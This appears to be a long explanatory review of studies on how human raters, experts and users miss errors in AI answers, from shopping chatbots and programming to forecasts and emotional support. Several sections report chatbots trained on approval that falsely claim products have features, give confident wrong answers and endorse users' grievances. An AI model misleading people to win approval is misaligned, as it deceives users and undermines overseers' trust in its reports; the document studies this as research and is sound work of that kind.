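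The shop's design also makes deception unusually easy to reward. The customer can get information only from the chatbot, much as the reward models in the reading experiment were not shown the story. This is realistic for a shop, however, since people often ask for advice because they cannot check the facts themselves. The results apply most directly to questions the user cannot check, and less to requests where the user can see at once whether the answer works.

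### What hindsight feedback can miss

A customer who learns only about the product she bought can still be misled about the others. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that the $950 one was the only option that met her requirement. She bought it and the racks were adjustable, so she would not have learned from the outcome that she could have saved $180. The purchase scores 0.81 for utility, and she would have no reason to rate it lower.

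Giving the customer full information about every product, which the researchers call "oracle hindsight", should remove this incentive. In the simulations, it brought satisfaction and utility closer together. Real customers rarely get such information. For more complicated advice, such as which career to choose, even the outcome of the chosen option may take years to appear, and it may have many causes.

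The chatbots were trained only on shopping conversations, but their scores on two other benchmarks also changed. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, training on immediate feedback lowered accuracy from 57 to 50 per cent on question answering and from 58 to 51 per cent on summaries. Training with hindsight raised accuracy slightly, to 58 per cent on question answering and 60 per cent on summaries. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, immediate feedback made almost no difference (0.44 to 0.43), while hindsight raised the average to 0.50. These results suggest that the training had a wider effect on truthfulness, but the evidence is inconsistent.

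### Later tests of the same chatbots

No independent team appears to have repeated either human study. The nearest follow-up to RLHS, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same group. It tested chatbots from the earlier project in 3,600 shopping scenarios. The study controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted, and an AI model classified the chatbot's claims. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B said that the cheapest product had the feature.

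| What the chatbot knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Unlike the human study, this comparison includes the chatbot before training. After training, the chatbot was slightly more reliable when a product had the feature and far less reliable in the other two cases. Customers could therefore infer much less than before from its claim that a product had it.

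The researchers also tried to find out whether the chatbot could still work out the facts about the product. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its beliefs. Its beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the training seems to have altered what the chatbot told customers more than what it could work out from the table. The measure is indirect, since a model's multiple-choice probabilities may not match whatever guides its replies in conversation. If the measure is roughly right, the information needed for an honest reply was still in the model after training.

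## How well people catch errors as questions get harder

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment could not check the chatbot's claims until they had bought something, whereas anyone can redo a sum on paper. Most questions fall between these extremes, and approval is a better guide to correctness for some than for others. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured this with 32 models and questions that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible.

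### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. Some were base models, and others had gone through fine-tuning, preference training or both. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations and sizes of cities, science, and practical tasks such as alphabetizing a patient's drugs.

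Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. The researchers calibrated these scores with a survey. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, while unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97. The researchers put every question to the models in 15 phrasings, collected about 4.2 million responses, and used software to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response gives no answer; the model may refuse, say it doesn't know, or write something irrelevant.

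The tuned models gave more correct answers than the base models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, which they would have done if they had declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model answered 60 per cent correctly, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

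Preference training is only one possible cause of this shift. Nine of the tuned models had an exact base-model counterpart. Six of those nine were BLOOM models tuned on example tasks without preference data, and they also became less avoidant. The other three were Llama 2 models tuned with both SFT and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the two effects. In OLMo 3, researchers could separate the stages, and the model refused more often after DPO than after SFT.

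The drop in avoidance was also less bad than it sounds, because base models mostly avoided a question by writing text that nobody could read as an answer. Such text is no more useful than a wrong answer, but it is much easier to recognise as a failure, so a user who sees it will look elsewhere.

### Which wrong answers people accept

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people recruited online, most of them not experts, to judge the models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants typically accepted 10 to 40 per cent of wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

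The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. A long anagram is hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. One geography question was to name the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain. Checking the answer takes a map and population figures, and a wrong city looks as plausible as the right one. Whether a rater catches an error therefore depends more on how hard the answer is to check than on how hard the question is to answer.

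People could tell which questions were difficult, but they didn't become more suspicious of the answers. As a result, their approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the question is hard, even if they miss the same share of errors at every difficulty. Suppose they approve 95 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a model gets 90 per cent of easy questions right, fewer than 5 per cent of its approved answers to them are wrong. If it gets 30 per cent of hard questions right, about half of its approved answers to those are wrong.

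Training on approval could also discourage a model from declining to answer. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault did. If raters almost never approve a refusal but approve up to 40 per cent of wrong answers, a guess can earn more reward on average than a refusal, even when the guess is certain to be wrong.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

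The models in the main study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used external tools or wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. In a document accompanying the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the failures still occurred but not how often.

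Other evidence suggests that chatbots continued to become less likely to decline questions. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online misinformation, found that chatbots gave no answer to 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and to none of them a year later, according to the news site Popular Information. Preference training is not the only possible cause, since developers also gave chatbots better web access that year, which lets them attempt more questions.

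Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that AI tools may be inventing things less often, but that their remaining errors tend to come in polished, confident language, among statements that are mostly true. Users have less reason to check a model that is usually right, so they could miss a higher share of its errors even as the error rate falls. These observations support the claim that models still give confident wrong answers, but none of them repeats the graded experiment on current models, so they don't establish whether people now catch more or fewer of those errors.

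### Programming answers that look right

A programmer can often test an answer by running it, so programming should be one of the easier subjects to check. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They compared its responses with the answers the askers had accepted and with official documentation. By their count, 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one error.

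The researchers counted an answer as incorrect if it contained even one wrong statement. Answers to rarely viewed questions were incorrect more often (58 per cent) than answers to popular ones (45 per cent). Only 2 per cent of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once. Nearly half were logic errors, which let a program run but produce the wrong result.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the forum, to eight of the questions. The programmers had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each. They could run code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39 per cent of the time.

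Overall, the programmers favoured the more accurate answers. They chose the human answer in 65 per cent of comparisons and rated the human answers as more correct. But 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which ChatGPT was wrong five times out of eight, so about 63 per cent of those answers would have been wrong if the programmers had ignored correctness and seen every question equally often. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so 77 per cent is not clearly higher than 63 per cent. This suggests that correctness was not the reason they preferred ChatGPT in those cases.

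Ten of the 12 participants still named correctness as a main factor in their choices. Seven said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them that a wrong answer was right. Participants most often missed errors they could find only by running the code in a full programming environment or by reading long documentation. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. In a group this small, only a strong link would have shown up.

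Kabir and colleagues did not include a model from before preference training, so their study cannot show that training made ChatGPT's errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested that directly in their programming experiment. Kabir and colleagues did find that people miss many errors even when they can run the code, because they may not check the part that is wrong.

### Bugs that survive a fifty-minute review

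Perhaps 20 minutes was too short for five questions. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They were contractors from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline any task.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so there would be a record of known errors. Other contractors then reviewed the code without being told about the bugs. AI models also reviewed it, including CriticGPT, which the researchers had trained with RLHF to point out errors, an approach that builds on work by Saunders and colleagues in 2022. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed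 the code.

One of the paper's security questions shows a mistake that is easy to overlook. A program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a different folder called "/safedir2". Tests with ordinary files inside and outside the folder would not reveal the mistake, so a reviewer would have to think of a folder with a similar name.

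McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they had missed so much. The main reason they give is that the contractors made fewer comments than the AI critics. The contractors also sometimes didn't know the programming library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of how thorough it was. A reviewer may spend most of fifty minutes working out what a program does and have little time left to look at each line.

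The inserted bugs were harder to catch than typical errors, because the contractors had to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. People would presumably catch more of the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally, though the errors that remain after preference training may often be subtle too.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data and found hundreds of errors in answers that raters had called "flawless". Most of those answers didn't involve code. The count doesn't show what share of "flawless" answers contained an error. The critics also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

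### Forecasts, which nobody can check in time

A bug is already in the code when a reviewer reads it, but a rater has to approve or reject a model's forecast of next year's house prices before anyone knows the outcome. The rater can still judge whether the reasoning is sensible and the figures it cites are real.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and then may suddenly stop growing, as epidemics do. Their models gave a range of possible values with a probability for each part of the range. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

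CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome. The term in square brackets is 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, two models each give a 10 per cent chance of more than 1,000 cases, and there turn out to be 500. Their forecasts were equally good on whether cases would pass 1,000. But one model put its 10 per cent on 2,000 cases and the other on 2 million, a difference that would matter to someone planning hospital beds. This score reflects that difference. The part of it above 1,000 cases is 0.1² × 1,000 = 10 for the first model and 0.1² × 1,999,000 = 19,990 for the second.

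The researchers compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes. They used 100 simulated epidemics, in which cases rose exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down, and 100 series that grew in a straight line. The table compares the Instruct models' errors with the base models' at the longest range, 210 steps ahead.

| Model size | Type of series | Instruct model's median error, relative to base | Series where Instruct's error was over 10 times larger |
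|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Epidemic | 1.19 times | 41% |
| 405 billion | Epidemic | 33.9 times | 63% |
| 70 billion | Straight line | 1.21 times | 0% |
| 405 billion | Straight line | 1.00 times | 0% |

On the epidemics, the Instruct models extended the exponential growth too confidently. The error was severe on a large minority of series for the smaller model and on most for the larger one. Tuning made little difference on the straight lines. Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which the chat versions of Llama 2 forecast less accurately than the base versions.

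The researchers warn that their comparison combines RLHF with the rest of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, although they attribute the difference to RLHF in their appendix. The warning is more accurate, because SFT alone might have caused the change. The outcomes were also simulated. The researchers found similar errors in real data on measles, Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but there they compared more capable models with less capable ones, not assistants with their base models.

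The study includes an example of how little the text accompanying a forecast can reveal about its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. But its forecast followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. A rater at the time would have read a balanced paragraph that mentioned the right risk. No people rated any of the study's forecasts, however, so it doesn't show that raters like overconfident predictions.

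### Advice and research questions

Personal advice is also a kind of forecast, and the raters who produce preference data are usually less able to judge it than the user is. They often have to guess the user's circumstances, as InstructGPT's raters did, and they never learn how the advice turned out.

When nobody knows the answer to a research question, a rater cannot compare the conclusion with the truth but can still check much of the support for it. The main obstacle is the amount of reading. Checking a report's 40 citations at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and a reader who checks 20 random steps of a 100-step proof has a one-in-five chance of finding it.

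People can miss errors in a summary of a scientific paper if they don't read the paper. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes tests in which chatbots stated broader conclusions than the research supported. Peters, one of the researchers, said many of the original articles did not overstate their findings in this way. Newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse than older ones. The tests did not isolate the effect of preference training, but raters could not detect these overstatements from the summaries alone. Raters can easily check a summary against a short Reddit post, as they did in OpenAI's 2020 project, but few would check one against a long technical article.

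### What helps depends on why raters fail

Raters can give a wrong answer a good rating because they have too little time, because they know too little, or because the question has no established answer yet. The ratings look the same in each case, so a developer who sees only the ratings may choose the wrong remedy.

Raters who are short of time miss errors they could have found. Longer deadlines help somewhat, though the OpenAI contractors' experience suggests that they are not enough. Making each check faster may work better. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code inside the answer. An AI critic that points to a suspicious line also speeds up checking, because confirming a bug takes less time than finding one.

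Those measures help less when a rater wouldn't recognise the error even when looking straight at it. Developers can instead hire people who know the subject, or give raters a trusted solution to compare with. In OpenAI's project, contractors who judged critiques agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. Developers can also plant errors, as the project did, and count how many their raters miss. If raters miss as many with an hour as with ten minutes, they probably lack the knowledge to spot them.

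Raters can't check a prediction against an outcome that hasn't happened, however much time or expertise they have. Developers can postpone the rating, simulate the outcome as Liang and colleagues did, or score old forecasts once the results are in. Judging by Merrill and colleagues' results, the scoring rule also has to cover extreme predictions. On a set of simulated game worlds, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of the corresponding quantities.

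Developers can also teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Schellaert, one of Zhou's co-authors, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and miss errors at every level of difficulty. His claim about missed errors is too broad for anagrams and easy sums, but it fits the other subjects his team tested. The researchers propose using data on which errors people miss to train models to decline as often as they should.

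Ordinary approval ratings make it difficult to teach a model when to decline a question. Suppose raters approve 95 per cent of right answers and give a refusal half the credit of an approved answer. If they caught every error, a model would score higher on average by answering whenever its chance of being right was above about 53 per cent. That threshold falls to 47 per cent if they accept 10 per cent of wrong answers, and to 18 per cent if they accept 40 per cent. Raising the credit for refusals would correct this on questions where raters miss many errors, but it would make the model decline too often on questions where they catch nearly all of them.

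## Domain experts and crowd workers as judges of AI answers

If raters approve wrong answers because they don't know enough, developers can hire people who know more. Several studies test how much this helps by having experts and ordinary raters judge the same answers. Their definitions of "expert" range from anyone with a master's degree to scientists reading answers about their own papers.

### Planted errors and Elo ratings

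Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how experts and crowd workers judged answers with planted errors. They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each, with every kind in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. One kind was correct, three contained factual errors, and two had spelling or grammar mistakes. Minor factual errors were usually invented names or wrong numbers. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and seminars by a fictitious Dr. Monty Farquhar.

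On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. The 20 experts cost more, so they judged only 200 pairs, spending about two minutes on each. All the experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't specialists in the topics of the questions. Both groups had the same instructions and could declare a tie.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players. Each kind of answer starts with 1,000 points, and the ratings of any two, A and B, give an expected score for A:

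expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − expected score), and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An answer gains 16 points for beating one with the same rating and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher. The expected score comes from the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

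| Kind of answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

A long correct answer has an expected score of 0.83 against a long answer with several major errors based on the experts' ratings, but only 0.59 based on the crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers even rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated them far below. Neither group penalised a single minor error much.

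Wu and Aji also collected separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, to check whether the crowd workers had missed the errors or had noticed them but cared more about other things. Even when rating only accuracy, the crowd hardly distinguished short answers with several major errors, rated 955, from short correct answers, rated 963. That gap gives the correct answer an expected score of 0.51.

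On helpfulness, the experts rated long correct answers 229 points above short ones, compared with 62 points for the crowd. This preference may be reasonable, because a correct answer of 100 words usually contains more advice than one of 50. Of all the judges, including two AI models, the experts were the least biased towards length in their overall choices.

The crowd workers and experts rarely made the same choice for the same pair. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.08. The experts agreed hardly any better with GPT-4 (0.09), so careless crowd workers are not the only reason for the low figure. Many pairs had no clear winner, such as a short answer with spelling mistakes against a long one with a small factual error.

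The experts' ratings are also imprecise, since each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. These experts had no special knowledge of the topics, so they may have done better because they read more carefully. The study is therefore stronger evidence for hiring careful raters than for hiring specialists.

### Emotional support

Specialists contribute more when they know what to look for in a reply. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a varying number of crowd workers judge 200 text conversations in which one participant described a personal problem and another tried to help. The judges answered up to nine questions about each conversation, such as how far the helper validated the other's emotions. The questions came from four sets, with 21 questions in all.

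The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of its question-by-question results is 0.33.) Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

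The contrast was sharpest in a set of 50 conversations in which people practised supporting a troubled partner. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts disagreed in this way. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

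Individual crowd workers made this mistake less often than the 48 per cent figure suggests. A median of three workers judged each conversation, and if each independently erred one time in five, at least one of the three would err in 49 per cent of conversations. The experts also agreed only modestly with one another about dismissiveness, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.51, so some of these conversations may not have been clearly dismissive.

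Even after an hour of training, the crowd workers in another of the four sets agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not close the gap either.

People wrote the dismissive replies in that study. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) instead examined replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the user, how much it offered another way of seeing the situation, and how much it endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame.

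The model was more soothing when it played either a friend or a therapist. As a friend, it also endorsed the user's account more and offered other views less, while as a therapist it did the opposite. But lay raters gave the replies similar ratings for helpfulness and desirability. When two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement in a reply, a majority of lay raters saw it only 60 per cent of the time. They seldom saw endorsement where it was absent (specificity was 86 per cent), so their main error was missing it.

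Some of these users may have been right about who was to blame. Chi and colleagues also did not track what happened to people who received such replies, and they describe the harm as plausible but not established. The lay ratings do show that a developer who relied on them could change how often a model takes the user's side without seeing approval change.

### How often experts agree with one another

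Experts can serve as a standard for other raters only if they mostly agree with each other, and several large projects have measured whether they do. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, OpenAI had people in the relevant occupation rank work by professionals and AI models without telling them who had made it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers asked experts to compare ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five experts judging each pair.

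HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives physicians a narrower task. They decide whether an AI's answer to a health question meets a stated criterion, such as one about when to refer someone to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians.

None of these three projects reports how a crowd would have judged the same material. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

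| Material | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work | People in the same occupation | 71% between experts |
| AI-written research reports | Experts | 58% between experts |
| Answers to health questions | Physicians | 55–75% between physicians; split verdicts in 22.5% of cases |
| Answers to open-ended requests | Equal numbers of experts and crowd workers | Weighted kappa of 0.27 |

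Zhang and colleagues calculated the MultiPref figure for all the annotators together, so it mixes agreement within each group with agreement between the groups. It cannot show whether the experts agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did.

GDPval's professionals agreed with each other about as often as the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers (73 per cent), even though the professionals spent over an hour on each comparison. Their expertise may still have helped, because two competent pieces of professional work may be much closer in quality than two answers from an early chatbot, and closer pairs are harder to rank.

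Experts who often disagree can also be fairly accurate judges. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 70 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree when both are right (49 per cent) or both are wrong (9 per cent), giving the 58 per cent in the table. A majority of five such experts would be right 84 per cent of the time. But the agreement rate alone can't show that experts are accurate, because it would also be 58 per cent if neither report were better and 70 per cent of experts preferred the same one as a matter of taste.

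The physicians' agreement looks better than it is because they judged that the answer met the criterion 77 per cent of the time. Two physicians who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree in 35 per cent of cases. The real physicians disagreed in about 22 per cent, which is only a little over a third less than chance would produce.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement and mostly failed to find it. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A developer couldn't remove most of the disagreement, then, by screening out unusually strict or lenient doctors. The criterion being applied explained 15.8 per cent of the variation, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or on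 chance. Medical specialty and answer length made little difference.

The choice of experts still affects how accurate an automatic grader appears. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same 5,750 AI answers. Most of the first group were residents, who are still in training, and the second group were more senior doctors. A grader based on GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 out of 1 when checked against the first group's verdicts and 0.74 against the second's.

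### Errors that experts don't look for

Experts can also agree because they have all skipped the same check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists and engineers as they judged an AI model's answers to questions about their own papers. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that often invented details of its sources.

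The scientists first commented freely on the answers. All ten noticed places where the model had misunderstood their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. One scientist had asked what a diffractive optic is. The model gave a fluent account of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, which is how such a device works. The scientist pointed out this omission, which few readers outside the field would have caught.

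But only one of the ten set out to check the citations. A few others found false ones by chance, including one who spotted mistakes in their own name. After the researchers gave them a checklist of possible errors, the scientists found many more false citations. According to the paper's summary of results, eight scientists found them at this stage, although the text names only five.

The scientists knew enough to check an author's name or a page number, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that they were short of time and didn't realise that models invent citations. Software could have checked these details, as could a crowd worker with a checklist and access to a library catalogue. But the checklist had 34 questions, and the scientists found it tiring.

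An earlier stage of the project shows that a non-specialist can notice faults that specialists miss. Two scientists and an AI developer separately described what was wrong with 68 answers. Their descriptions contained 49 distinct codes, a few of them for good qualities. The scientists and the developer had 20 codes in common, while 15 were used only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. The developer concentrated on how well the model extracted information and handled different formats, and the scientists on scholarly quality and consistency. In one case, the developer noted only that an answer lacked detail, while a scientist saw that it had left out the main test of a piece of equipment and so got the order of events wrong.

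### When disagreement is a mistake

When two raters disagree, showing each what the other noticed is one way to tell a mistake from a difference in preference. A scientist who learns that a citation is false will usually lower her rating, so her first rating was a mistake. Someone who wanted a short answer won't change his mind on learning that another person enjoyed the long one.

Zhang and colleagues' examples from MultiPref and a similar dataset include many disagreements of the second kind. One user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift and received answers of 356 and 53 words. Another had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One answer discussed the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other explained only why the thought experiment seems absurd. A physicist can check whether each answer is correct, but a beginner can better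 judge which one she understands.

Experts have even less authority when judging creative writing. When a user asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", raters disagreed about which of two nonsense verses was better. Such differences in taste contributed to 14 per cent of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref and 22 per cent of those in the other dataset. A poet might give better reasons for choosing one verse, but another poet could reasonably choose the other. Even the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study disagreed about style, with some asking for full technical detail and others calling the same amount wordy.

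Other disagreements arise because the request leaves something out. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other began to behave like one. To know which the user wanted, a judge would need another sentence from the user rather than more expertise.

The HealthBench data support this distinction. When a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. That would raise a 20 per cent rate of disagreement to 39 per cent. When medicine itself had no settled answer, the odds did not rise, possibly because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they would not agree on a treatment. But missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would help in some cases but leave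 most of the disagreement in place.

Experts are sometimes the wrong authority. In one set of nine questions, Kumar and colleagues asked how a reply would make the person with the problem feel, such as whether they would feel understood. The people who had shared their problems also rated the replies, and their ratings are the nearest thing to a ground truth here. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

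Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd workers and the people seeking support may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. A person may also feel understood by a reply that endorses a mistaken grievance without being helped by it, and a clinician may be better placed to see the problem. Whether the user or the expert should have the final say depends on whether the developer wants to know how the reply feels or what effect it is likely to have.

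Zhang and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a spread of ratings instead of a single score. Their version was better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to avoid imposing one group's taste on everyone. But raters are also divided when half of them miss an invented fact and half catch it. The predicted spread doesn't show who was wrong, so a developer would still need someone to check the facts.

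### Expert labels as training data

Wu and Aji did not train any models, but their ratings allow a rough prediction of how training on each group's ratings would change a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question with a short correct answer half the time and a long answer with several major errors the other half. Suppose also that a reward model reproduces one group's ratings exactly, and that training reaches the ideal KL-penalised solution with β set to 1. Training on the crowd's ratings would then lower the share of correct answers from 50 to 42 per cent, while training on the experts' ratings would raise it to 69 per cent.

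If both answers were long, either group's ratings would raise the share of correct answers, to 59 per cent with the crowd and 83 per cent with the experts. Expert labels should therefore make the most difference where the wrong answer has a superficial advantage such as length. This prediction is based on errors that the experimenters planted, many of them easy to see. Experts too may miss the errors left in a modern model's answers.

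None of these studies tested the prediction by training one assistant on experts' preferences and another on crowd workers' preferences for the same answers. MultiPref would suit this experiment because both groups judged every pair. Researchers could train two copies of one SFT model on the same pairs, each with one group's labels, and compare their scores on tests with answer keys. They would also need to give both groups the same instructions and time. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of better training and feedback, such as OpenAI gave its contractors in the 2020 summary project, for an effect of expertise.

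Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, did train on experts' judgments, but their aim was to imitate each expert's scoring. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Depending on the expert, the model gave exactly the same score 2 to 34 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 22 to 46 per cent afterwards. Part of the difficulty is that the experts' own scoring was inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were unchanged, although the rest moved by just one point.

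In a second method, the researchers edited the model using a few of each expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of the scoring criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. Across experts, the edited models matched 36 per cent of scores for technical validity but only 4 per cent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge technical validity largely from the proposal's text, while judging innovativeness requires outside knowledge and personal judgment. These results measure how well a model copies an expert's scores, not whether an assistant trained on those scores would write better proposals.

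The time experts need limits how far developers can rely on them. At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to judge 61,000 pairs, the number in UltraFeedback. But a developer may need far fewer. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule of diminishing returns, cutting 100,000 comparisons to 10,000 would reduce the best achievable gain by only about 11 per cent where data are the limiting factor.

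An expert label that costs ten times as much as a crowd label could be worth the price if it corrects an error that most crowd workers share, since more crowd labels would only repeat that error. If experts' labels only vary less at random, averaging extra crowd labels may give the same accuracy for less money.

Another way to save money is to use experts' verdicts to test an AI judge, which then rates the remaining answers. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, with a median kappa of 0.60. GDPval's automated grader agreed with professionals 66 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points less than they agreed among themselves. Such a judge may also miss errors that the experts overlook. For example, a judge tested against the ten scientists' first impressions could have scored well without checking any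 citations.

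## What user votes and ratings show in deployed assistants

Expert judgments are expensive, but a deployed assistant collects free ones whenever users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users also know things that hired raters don't, such as what they meant by a request and whether the advice worked. But someone who asks about her own quarrel or business idea may want to hear that she is right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' clicks, and withdrew it within days.

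### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

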